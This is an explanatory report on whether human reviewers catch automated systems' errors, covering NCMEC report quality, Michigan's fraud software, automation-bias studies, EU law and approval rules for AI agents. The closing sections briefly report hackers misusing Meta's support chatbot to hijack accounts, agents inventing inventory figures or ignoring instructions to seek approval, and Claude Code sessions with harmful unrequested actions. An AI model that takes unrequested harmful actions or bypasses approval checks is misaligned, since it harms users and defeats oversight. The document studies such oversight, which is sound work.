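The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, and all but about 170,000 came from companies. This total includes the Amazon reports, and the ones that Amazon later retracted make up about 5 percent of it. The drop from 36.2 million reports in 2023 does not mean that abuse fell, because in 2024 NCMEC began letting large platforms combine reports about the same viral image. Meta, the largest reporter, was the only company using this feature when Souras described it to Congress.

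NCMEC sorts reports into two categories. A referral contains enough information for the police to act on, usually details of the user, the imagery and a possible location. An informational report has too little information or concerns a viral image that people have already reported many times. In 2025, NCMEC counted more than 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports. Together they total 23.3 million, two million more than the number of reports it received.

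This is probably because one report can concern several places. If a man in one country exchanges images with someone in another, NCMEC counts the report in the total for each relevant jurisdiction. Dividing 4.5 million by 21.3 million therefore does not show that 21 percent of reports were poor. The informational category is also a bad measure of quality because it includes complete and accurate reports about viral images.

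A better measure is the share of company reports that lacked enough information to determine where the offence happened, which was more than 10 percent. NCMEC still makes these reports available to federal agencies, but it can't send them to the right local police force. Amazon's training-data reports could account for about half of them. Without Amazon, the share would have been nearer 5 percent, which is still about a million reports.

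NCMEC names 12 companies whose reports lacked this information more than half the time. One is the dating app Grindr, where the share of reports with any location information fell from 35 percent in 2024 to 4 percent in 2025. Another is X.AI, Elon Musk's AI company. More than 90 percent of its reports were originally unusable because they contained too little information about the user. After NCMEC raised the problem with X Corp., X.AI resubmitted all its past reports with more information.

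### A wider duty to report

The content of the reports changed while platforms were automating. In May 2024 the US enacted the REPORT Act, which requires platforms to report the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking as well as abuse images. Trafficking reports rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025. Shehan attributes this to the law and says the earlier figures were far too low because reporting had been voluntary. Enticement reports rose by 158 percent in 2025, to 1.4 million.

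The new duties make it harder to tell how automation affected the quality of reports, because platforms would have sent more doubtful reports under the new law even if people had written every one. A known abuse image can be matched against a database, but enticement usually happens in conversation, where someone has to work out who is a child, who is an adult and what the adult wants. A company that fears breaking the law also has a reason to report anything that might qualify.

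Investigators complained about many of these reports. Police closed 28 percent of Facebook reports and 36 percent of Instagram reports because they contained too little information to open an investigation, The Washington Times (2026) reports. NCMEC described "consistency and quality issues" with nearly 1.2 million of Meta's 2025 reports on enticement and trafficking, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*. NCMEC also objected to duplicates, violent material unrelated to children, and errors by software that estimates users' ages.

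In a letter to Grassley on 19 May, Meta (2026) answered that the REPORT Act had caused part of the increase and that it had made more than 100 technical improvements since May 2024. It also blamed NCMEC for some of the burden on the police. In September 2025 the two organisations had agreed on a new category for reports of less serious sexual conversations, which NCMEC was not supposed to send directly to the police task forces, but a coding error at NCMEC sent them there anyway. Meta says that correcting the error reduced the number of reports reaching the task forces, excluding those about abuse images, by about 45 percent.

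If Meta's figure is right, a routing fault, rather than Meta's judgment, caused much of the problem in late 2025. But the error can't explain complaints from before September, because the category did not yet exist. Meta accepts that expanded scanning on Instagram produced a wave of duplicate and near-duplicate reports in mid-2025, a problem it has since fixed.

The age-estimating software shows why investigators need an explanation as well as a prediction. It uses a user's profile, activity and contacts to estimate age, and may classify someone who claims to be an adult as a child. Meta then reports a sexual conversation with that user as possible child exploitation. Police told the company that its reports did not explain the age estimate well enough for a judge to let them demand records. Many of these estimates may have been correct, but police could not act on them without an explanation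 to give the judge.

Meta rewrote the explanation in March 2025. It also began including users' profile text and at least 30 messages from the conversation, in case the user had mentioned their age. Since December, it has added a warning to reports where the only evidence that a child is involved is the software's estimate. The warning lets the police see how much the case depends on a prediction, but it does not make the prediction more accurate.

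### Which bad reports would a reviewer have stopped?

In April 2026, Grassley opened an inquiry into eight companies that submitted 81 percent of the 2025 reports. NCMEC's complaints about the companies suggest that human review would have prevented only some of the failures.

A reviewer would most clearly help with irrelevant material. TikTok routinely reported content that had nothing to do with child exploitation, and some of Meta's reports included gore because of a fault in how its system grouped files. Almost anyone who opened those reports would have noticed. But Discord used reviewers and still sent adult pornography and gore. It promised to make sure that reviewers attached only files that might show child abuse, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*. The instructions or the reporting form may have led them to attach too much.

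When reports lack locations, better automation is probably more useful than another reviewer, because a reviewer who correctly recognises a crime can't supply an internet address that the company did not save. Grindr's remedies include keeping location data for flagged users and connecting its systems directly to the CyberTipline, which will make its reporting more automated. X.AI rebuilt its software to add names, email addresses and internet addresses to its reports.

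Some reports failed for both reasons. Police gave feedback on some of Snapchat's reports and considered more than 80 percent of those unusable. Officers may be more likely to comment on bad reports than on good ones, so the figure probably overstates the problem. Snapchat has responded by including more of the conversation, along with evidence that the suspect knew the child's age. Software can attach the messages, but someone still has to judge whether they show that the suspect knew the child's age.

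In August 2026, NCMEC told Grassley that all eight companies had significantly improved their reports. The Senate Judiciary Committee credits the inquiry, but NCMEC had already seen better reports from Amazon, Grindr and X.AI in early 2026, and Meta and X.AI had made progress in 2025. Public pressure may well have sped up the other improvements. TikTok had told NCMEC that it was busy with other priorities and could not say when it would fix its reports. After Grassley intervened, it promised several improvements within 60 days and began meeting NCMEC every two weeks.

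The August letter describes changes to procedures but does not show how many more children the police have found. A simple test would be to compare the share of reports that lead to an investigation when a person reviewed them before sending and when nobody did. Companies already tell NCMEC which files their staff have viewed, and the police give feedback on some reports. If the police gave feedback on a random sample, NCMEC could make this comparison without asking platforms for anything new.

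### The reports that platforms did not send

Sending fewer bad reports is an improvement only if serious reports still get through. NCMEC criticised Meta for failing to escalate 11 reports in which a child had expressed suicidal thoughts. Meta replied that NCMEC had asked it to limit such alerts to the most urgent cases. Meta also said that it contacts emergency services directly when it believes someone is in imminent danger, whether or not it sends a report to NCMEC.

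Both organisations may have acted reasonably. If every mention of suicide produces an urgent alert, NCMEC staff will soon have too many to handle, and they may miss the child who needs help that night. A narrower rule will sometimes exclude a child who is in danger. A person reviewing each alert would face the same trade-off, because they would still need a rule for what counts as urgent. Meta has since changed its training and procedures for these reports, which suggests people's decisions were part of the problem.

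Missed reports are harder to find than bad ones, but reports from the public can reveal some of them. NCMEC noticed that Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, had sent far fewer reports than the public had about groups on the platform that push children into harming themselves or others. Roblox has since retrained its reporting staff and worked with NCMEC on recognising such cases.

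## When does a human reviewer catch the machine's errors?

Amazon's and Discord's reports to the CyberTipline suggest that human review can make a big difference or very little. The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from Michigan's unemployment agency, which accused tens of thousands of people of fraud between 2013 and 2015, sometimes through software alone and sometimes with staff involved.

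### Michigan's fraud accusations

The software, called MiDAS, compared the wages that employers reported with what claimants had told the agency, and sent a questionnaire to anyone whose records did not match. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, MiDAS treated anyone who failed to answer within 10 or 14 days as having lied on purpose. It did the same to people who picked certain multiple-choice answers, even if they also indicated that they had not meant to give false information. MiDAS could not judge intent, which separates fraud from a mistake. It then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could seize tax refunds and wages.

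Michigan's unemployment agency stopped letting software decide fraud cases in August 2015 and later re-examined the software's decisions. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93 percent of the findings were wrong, based on a review of only some of the cases. The final results, published in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), cover 62,784 findings that the accused had not appealed.

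| Who made the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The cases were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the investigators may have received stronger ones. The difference is still large enough to suggest that staff prevented many false accusations. But human review was hardly a success, since 44 percent of the fraud findings from that process were wrong.

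A rule for calculating wages helps explain why staff did so badly. By May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and reversed 47.5 percent of them, according to its interim release, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72 percent of those reversals, the original finding rested on a rule that spread a person's wages evenly over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 in each of 13 weeks, including the weeks on benefits. Employees who followed the rule would reach the wrong answer however careful they were. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the method.

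Without those reversals, the rate for staff-involved cases would have been about 13 percent. That probably understates the staff's errors, because some of the cases may have had other faults as well. It may also overstate the errors in the original findings, because the agency reversed these cases unless an employer supplied weekly wages, and employers often didn't.

"Staff involvement" could also be minimal. A claimant, Hyon Pak, answered a questionnaire by hand in 2012. Two years later an employee typed his answers into MiDAS and opened fraud cases, and about four hours after that the software closed them with findings against him. In Kristen Mendyk's case, an agency witness testified that an examiner had made the decisions. But every step in the log was labeled "batch", which meant automatic processing, and the steps were seconds apart, between eight in the evening and one in the morning.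 If the agency counted such cases as involving staff, the 44 percent includes some that nobody examined.

Even when examiners decided cases, they had to apply the same rules as MiDAS, which treated a failure to respond as fraud. An examiner opened a case against Patti Jo Cahoo, who did not answer the questionnaire. The agency billed her $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty.

The consequences lasted about a decade. In 2017, the agency was refunding $20.8 million. In January 2024, a court gave final approval to a separate $20 million settlement, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). More than 3,000 people share it, according to *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, a notice from the claimants' lawyers, Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers. The review had reversed about 44,000 findings,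 but a 2019 court decision had cut the number of people eligible for payment, as the State of Michigan (2022) acknowledged.

Michigan also banned fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies, and staff must now review every accusation. In 2021, a lawyer for claimants told Bridge Michigan that he still got daily calls about similar problems. These complaints are what one would expect if the state had added a reviewer but left much of the system unchanged, though his callers are not a representative sample.

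### A review programme that changed nothing

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which rules on disputed claims for veterans' benefits, provides a better-controlled test, although it involved no AI. From 2003 to 2016, a team of staff attorneys did an extra check on a randomly chosen 5 to 10 percent of judges' draft decisions. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader et al., 2019) compared the checked drafts with the rest, using nearly 600,000 cases. The check had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed to the courts or how often a court sent the case back. Because the selection was random and the sample was large, chance or a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain this result.

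The attorneys were well qualified, so the fault probably lay in what the Board asked them to find. The Board told Congress that 91 to 95 percent of its decisions were accurate. But when veterans appealed decisions the team had passed as free of error, the court returned nearly three-quarters of them, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019). Like a platform's reversal rate, this is not the error rate for all decisions, but it shows that the reviewers and the court applied very different standards.

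According to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), testimony from the audit office of the US Congress, the programme's reviewers by then reported only errors that the Board considered "undebatable", and most of the team had to agree on each one. The judge who had written the draft could ignore their advice, and nobody recorded whether judges corrected the errors. About three-quarters of the court's reasons for returning cases concerned inadequate explanations. Whether an explanation is adequate is usually debatable, so the reviewers were not looking for the kind of fault to which the court most often objected.

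In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude that the Board used the programme to give Congress an appearance of accuracy. Ames once ran the review office and designed a pilot of an alternative, so he knows the programme well but is not a neutral observer. A platform that checks samples of its automated decisions could also easily end up with a good accuracy figure and no fewer errors.

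### What experiments find

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested for it by asking tutors and paid online participants to make judgments about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, the tutors answered incorrectly 66 percent of the time and the online participants 75.5 percent of the time. People who saw no AI suggestion made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions, so the wrong labels caused some of the errors.

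The form of an AI's suggestion can greatly affect whether a person catches its errors. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) had 450 people in Germany report illegal posts in a mock social media feed and choose the law each post broke. One group saw a single AI recommendation with a reason, and another saw arguments for and against several laws.

| | One recommendation | Arguments for and against |
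|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46% | 74% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 87% | 82% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

At face value, the slower design gives more correct answers overall only if the AI is wrong more than about 14 percent of the time. But the difference in the second row could be due to chance, and the real break-even point could be much lower. People were most easily misled when the AI suggested a law close to the right one. The arguments did not improve the reasons people wrote in their reports, which matters if a platform hopes reviewers will give users better explanations.

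Other studies suggest that reviewers should see evidence rather than a verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports ten experiments in which people fact-checked AI-written sentences. Search results and selected evidence alone did not make people rely on the AI too much, but adding its verdict and confidence score did. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who saw an AI's explanation worked quickly but trusted it too much and became less accurate. People who saw relevant passages from the source were faster than those who had the whole document, and about as accurate.

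Some errors are also harder to catch than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' emissions tables. Participants caught 82 percent of misspelled numbers but only 31 percent of errors that required an understanding of the rules for the task. Catching moderation errors often requires similar understanding, because a reviewer has to know, for instance, whether a rule against slurs covers someone quoting abuse they received. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

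Most of these participants were doing an unfamiliar task for a small payment. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks like those in their own jobs. Three of the nine also tested experts on such tasks, and they found much weaker bias than the other six. That is a good reason not to apply the 66 percent figure to professional moderators.

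In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) had 25 professional Snapchat moderators each judge 2,400 English text posts, some with an explanation of why the post supposedly broke the rules. A tenth of the posts were harmless, and another tenth came with a wrong explanation. The errors did not significantly change the moderators' accuracy. Explanations that marked the offending words saved 1.34 seconds per post. General descriptions of the rule saved no time, and most moderators consulted them only when in doubt. Experienced moderators can apparently ignore bad advice, at least on short posts in a familiar language. But the study could have missed a small effect, and all the moderators knew that someone had reported the posts, even when they saw no explanation.

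To catch the machine's errors, a reviewer must know the right answer as well as resist the machine's influence. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared over 420 online participants with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions that ranged from factual research to spotting deception. The model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9 percent of items. That potential gain was hard to realise because the model's confidence was often as high for wrong answers as for right ones. Sending people its low-confidence cases raised overall accuracy from 68.9 to 69.3 percent. Platforms that reserve human review for such cases face the same difficulty, although moderators know their rules far better than these participants knew the subjects.

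### Does requiring a reviewer make a bad system look acceptable?

Ben Green, a scholar of government technology, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people generally can't provide the oversight the policies require, and instead defer to the algorithm when it is wrong or overrule it when it is right. He also argued that the promise of oversight lets agencies adopt algorithms the public would otherwise reject, and shifts responsibility from the officials who chose the system to the employees who operate it.

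In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on the nearest person. That person protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew failed to regain control. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, although years of automation had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions. A moderator who approves a recommendation every few seconds is similarly exposed to blame, because the record will show that the moderator made the decision.

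People who build an enforcement system can use human involvement in its decisions as a defence. In the Michigan litigation, two companies that had worked on MiDAS argued that human examiners, not software, had decided at least four of the five claimants' cases. They also blamed the agency, which had set the decision rules. The court let the case continue because those rules had determined the outcome whoever applied them, and because both companies had helped to develop or manage the system. The ruling was preliminary and did not establish that either company was liable.

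The best reply to Green is that some forms of oversight do work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 law students on debt cases in which the person being sued had not responded. An AI assistant checked each legal requirement and linked its answer to the relevant passages in the court files. With the assistant, students were 6.0 percent more accurate and 25.9 percent faster than students working alone. The students had more time than court staff do, so the result shows what is possible under good conditions.

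Unaided human review in the same court had serious faults. Worledge and colleagues examined 188 cases that the Los Angeles court had decided in the debt collector's favour. The court should have refused judgment in 4 percent of them, and in another 10 percent it should have awarded less because the amounts did not match. These errors are not an argument against having human reviewers.

Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all, then produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both to public review. The proposal would not remove people from every decision. The successes with law students and Snapchat moderators support the proposal because in both cases someone tested the arrangement with the people and material involved.

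### How EU law treats a token reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that the person consents to or that a contract requires, but in those two cases the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

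European data protection authorities say in their guidance that a company can't avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve each one without reading it. Oversight must be meaningful, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The DSA's rule on complaints, Article 20(6), also uses the word "solely", which raises the same question of whether approval without real review is enough.

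The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor credit score. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency gave only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no effective protection, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which understood it, would not have counted as the decision-maker.

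Under the ruling, a reviewer's influence on the decision matters more than their presence. If moderators approve nearly every ban that software recommends, a user could argue that the recommendation was itself the decision. That argument might fail because the Court didn't specify how much reliance on a score counts as drawing "strongly" on it, and the user would also have to show that losing the account had a significant effect. High agreement may also mean that the software is usually right. A court would need to know how the review works to tell whether moderators agree because the software is accurate or because their review is a formality.

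### Conditions for a useful review

The reviewer needs enough time to examine the case. The Snapchat moderators averaged 18 seconds on a short text post, but individual averages ranged from about 7 to 45 seconds. Attorneys at the Los Angeles court have about four minutes for a case file that averages 55 pages, while the research assistants who checked the same kind of file for Worledge and colleagues took 14 minutes. No single minimum would suit both tasks. A platform could have skilled reviewers decide a sample of cases without a quota, then compare their speed and accuracy with those of the normal queue. But extra time alone may not help much. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who spent longer missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures.

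Reviewers also need information that the software lacked. In the interim Michigan review, 15 percent of reversals followed new information from the claimant, and another 7.5 percent relied on information that had reached the agency after the original decision. Rereading the original file would not have corrected those cases. A platform would therefore need to show reviewers the user's explanation and the surrounding conversation, ideally before they see the software's recommendation.

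Independence is harder to achieve inside one company. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a platform's second review uses the same policy, training and tools as the first. If the policy is wrong, as Michigan's wage rule was, the second reviewer will usually repeat the mistake. Someone therefore has to be able to question the rule as well as its application.

It should also be as easy to disagree with the software as to agree. A consultant on the Michigan project, who wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud, proposed that examiners review the software's recommendations but get a manager's approval if they disagreed. Such a rule gives a busy examiner a reason to agree. Beck and colleagues found that even having to type in a correction made participants reject fewer of the AI's figures. Their overall accuracy did not fall, because they also rejected fewer correct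 figures. Platforms could avoid the imbalance by asking reviewers for a short reason whether they agree or disagree.

When a reviewer disagrees with the machine, the reviewer's decision must take effect, or someone must explain why it didn't. The veterans' board did neither. The decision also needs to reach whoever maintains the rules, since thousands of Michigan cases contained the same fault.

How often reviewers overrule the software is a useful warning sign. If the software is wrong in 5 percent of cases and reviewers overrule it in 0.5 percent, they are catching at most a tenth of its errors. But overruling it more often is not necessarily better, because reviewers also overturn correct decisions. Suppose a reviewer catches 60 percent of the software's errors and wrongly overturns 2 percent of its correct decisions. The table shows the result for 10,000 decisions in three situations.

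| Decisions reviewed | Software's errors | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors left | Overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, software wrong in 5% | 500 | 300 | 190 | 390 | 4.9% |
| All, software wrong in 1% | 100 | 60 | 198 | 238 | 2.6% |
| Appeals only, software wrong in 40% | 4,000 | 2,400 | 120 | 1,720 | 25.2% |

With the same skill and effort, the reviewer slightly improves the first set of decisions but makes the second worse. As software gets better, checking every decision can therefore do more harm than good unless the reviewers improve too. The same reviewer is far more useful on appeals, where the software's errors are concentrated and the user can explain what it missed.

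A platform can't calculate these two percentages from its ordinary records, because it doesn't know which decisions were wrong. It can measure them by mixing posts with known answers into the review queue and attaching wrong recommendations to some of them, much as Calabrese and colleagues did at Snapchat. The test must include hard cases in every language the reviewers handle, since reviewers who catch an obvious mistake in English may still miss a misclassified joke in Tamil.

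## What should human-review rules for AI agents take from this record?

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions with software tools on someone's behalf. It might read a customer's order, decide on a refund, pay it and email the customer. A company that uses an agent has much the same options for human review as a platform. People can approve each action in advance, check some actions later, or hear complaints. Only some of the lessons from the moderation record apply to that choice.

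Most moderation decisions resemble one another, and a platform can reverse most of them. An agent's actions vary more, and some can't be undone. A shop can restore a wrongly deleted review, but it can't unsend an email or easily get out of a sale its agent agreed to by mistake.

An agent's actions also depend on one another, so an error can affect later steps in a way that wrongly removing one post doesn't affect the next. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure and then orders far too much stock or too little. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, errors are independent and nothing corrects them, it will complete only about 82 percent of 20-step tasks without a mistake.

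People harmed by a mistake may also have no dealings with the agent. Suppose an agent on an online marketplace wrongly decides that a parcel never arrived. It refunds the buyer, takes the money back from the seller and lowers the courier's rating. The buyer has no reason to complain. The courier may get less work without learning why, and so not know there is a decision to appeal.

### Which findings carry over

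The clearest lesson from 2020 is that the default for unchecked cases determines which errors a system makes. YouTube removed many videos that nobody had time to check, while Facebook left many posts waiting for review. Somebody must likewise decide whether an AI agent's action goes ahead when no reviewer is free. Waiting is usually the safer default for an action that nobody can undo.

Permission should depend on the action as well as on the agent. Amazon's million retracted reports came from software that was good enough for filtering training data but not for sending reports. Similarly, an agent reliable enough to draft a fraud report may not be reliable enough to send one. The closest precedents in moderation for an agent's irreversible actions are police reports and permanent account deletions, and both went badly wrong when nobody examined the case properly.

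When an appeal shows that a decision was wrong, the system must also be corrected. Meta left a wrongly banned cartoon in its matching database even after more than 200 successful appeals. Correcting agents is harder because the same fault can cause different errors. An agent that misreads a returns policy may wrongly refuse one customer a refund and give another the wrong deadline. Counting complaints about refunds would miss the deadline error, so the company also needs to record which rule or document the agent relied on.

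The platforms' accuracy figures do not carry over to AI agents. A platform that checks a thousand hate speech removals learns something about the next thousand, but an agent's error rate on password resets is little guide to how well it negotiates contracts. Appeals are also weaker evidence of agents' mistakes. On platforms, successful appeals give a minimum count of wrongful removals because authors usually notice that a post is missing. In the courier's case, that minimum would be zero, however many ratings the agent wrongly lowered. Companies that use agents therefore need random checks even more than platforms do.

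### What official rules require

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, monitor them and stay aware of automation bias. People must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output and stop the system safely. *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk covered by the Act, and must normally keep its logs for at least six months.

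Article 14 specifies a check before action only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two people must separately confirm the match, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. For other high-risk systems, oversight must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, so a company might have someone approve every decision or watch a dashboard with a stop button. In this respect, the DSA is stricter about a complaint over a deleted comment than Article 14 is about software that screens job applicants, though the GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions may also protect the applicant.

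These duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* says they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight.

The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk. Companies therefore can't avoid the high-risk rules by adding a person to the process, which removes one reason to employ a token reviewer. But many agents, probably including one that handles a shop's refunds, will fall outside the high-risk categories, so Article 14 will not require anyone to oversee them.

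Singapore's framework is guidance for organisations rather than a law, but it deals with agents more directly. It describes four levels of human involvement:

- A person reviews and approves every action.
- The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as any payment, and a person can take over at any time.
- The agent needs approval only at critical steps or after failures, for instance before it deletes a database or makes a payment above a set amount.
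- The agent works without approval, and people may audit its actions afterwards.

IMDA recommends that a person approve high-stakes or irreversible actions beforehand, and that organisations regularly audit whether human oversight still works. An organisation should monitor how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond. Where possible, software should block an action until a person approves it, because an agent may fail to follow an instruction to ask. The organisation itself decides which actions are irreversible, so these checks depend heavily on its judgment.

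Other regulators are addressing the subject too. Inside Global Tech lists publications on agents by the French, British and Spanish data protection authorities.

### Is a password reset reversible?

Dayos, an automation company that IMDA presents as a case study, uses an agent for internal IT requests. The company sorts requests by how serious an error would be, whether someone could undo it and whether human review is practical. The agent handles 60 percent of requests on its own, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a selection of these every two weeks. For another 30 percent, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the solution. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes.

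The Dayos system rests on the assumption that the company can undo every action in the largest group without lasting damage. That may be true inside one company, but in spring 2026 hackers misused Meta's AI support chatbot to reset passwords and take over other people's Instagram accounts. Meta blamed the underlying code, which did not properly check that the request came from the account's owner. Meta notified at least 20,225 people and disabled the chatbot, according to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*. GigaLaw's *Hackers Exploit Instagram Bug to Change Passwords for 34,000 Accounts* gives the higher figure of 34,000, from internal documents seen by the New York Times.

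Meta could return an account to its owner, but it could not restore the privacy of any messages the intruder had already read. The owner was not part of the conversation with the chatbot and had no chance to object. MacRumors (2026) reports that some victims could not recover their accounts through the AI and had no option to speak to a person. A password reset is therefore reversible only if the owner finds out quickly, can reach someone able to help and has lost nothing important in the meantime.

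A working ownership check in the software could have stopped these takeovers with far less effort than human approval of every reset. Human review of a sample of resets could still have revealed that the check was broken. The takeovers lasted about seven weeks, or roughly 410 a day if evenly spread, so a 2 percent sample of all resets would have included about eight takeovers a day. Reviewers who could see who owned each account would probably have noticed the problem within days. With an audit every two weeks, as at Dayos, more than 5,000 takeovers could have happened before the first audit.

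### Do people read the requests they approve?

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed data on how people supervise agents, mostly from its programming tool Claude Code. By default, the tool originally asked users to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

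Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but the number of interruptions doesn't measure how many accidents people prevented. In about a third of interruptions, people supplied missing technical information or corrections, and in 17 percent they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting also works only if people have time to act. Half of the agent's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and deleting a file takes far less time than that.

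Human involvement was also less common on harder work. Across Anthropic's business customers, it appeared in some form in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. Only 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible. Claude, Anthropic's model, made these classifications and tended to overestimate human involvement. If the 0.8 percent is roughly right, a rule that required approval only for irreversible actions would interrupt fewer than 1 percent of actions.

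In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default for many Claude Code users. The software blocks actions it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed at outside systems, and allows the rest. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues that constant approval requests tire people out and that software does the job better. Users had approved 97 percent of requests to carry out individual actions, but that figure alone proves little because most of the requests were probably harmless. The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude proposed. Some of those rejections will have been matters of taste, but people evidently think harder about a plan than about each of the many small steps in carrying it out.

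Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent, while the automated check stopped 937, or 89 percent. Only six of the commands the testers stopped had passed the automated check, so using both would have stopped 943. The testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

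This is strong evidence against asking people to approve everything, though it probably underestimates what a careful reviewer can do. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that stop less often. At Snapchat, professional moderators largely resisted planted errors. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often people or software would block harmless ones.

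Anthropic's data from real use suggests the same thing. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, so the check may not have caused the difference.

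The software developer Simon Willison agrees that confirmation fatigue is real and that the automated check is better than constant approval, but points out that it still misses 11 percent. That may be acceptable when the risk is a deleted scratch file, but not when it is the loss of a company's only copy of its customer records. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems, and its tool returns to manual approval after the check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

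The evidence therefore favours asking for human approval rarely, and only for important actions. Requiring approval for every action could make an agent more dangerous by using up the attention reviewers need for the important ones. But a company that replaces human approval with software should have to show that the software catches more errors than its reviewers do on the same actions.

### How Utah is withdrawing its reviewers

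Utah's pilot of AI prescribing starts with human approval and reduces it in stages. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows an AI from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed the medicine. The pilot permits 191 drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

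Accounts of the review differ. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the AI can prescribe in that class on its own, and a random sample of about 10 percent is reviewed after that. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Checking 250 renewals in each class would be a much better test, because 250 patients in total, spread across 191 drugs, would mean only one or two cases per drug.

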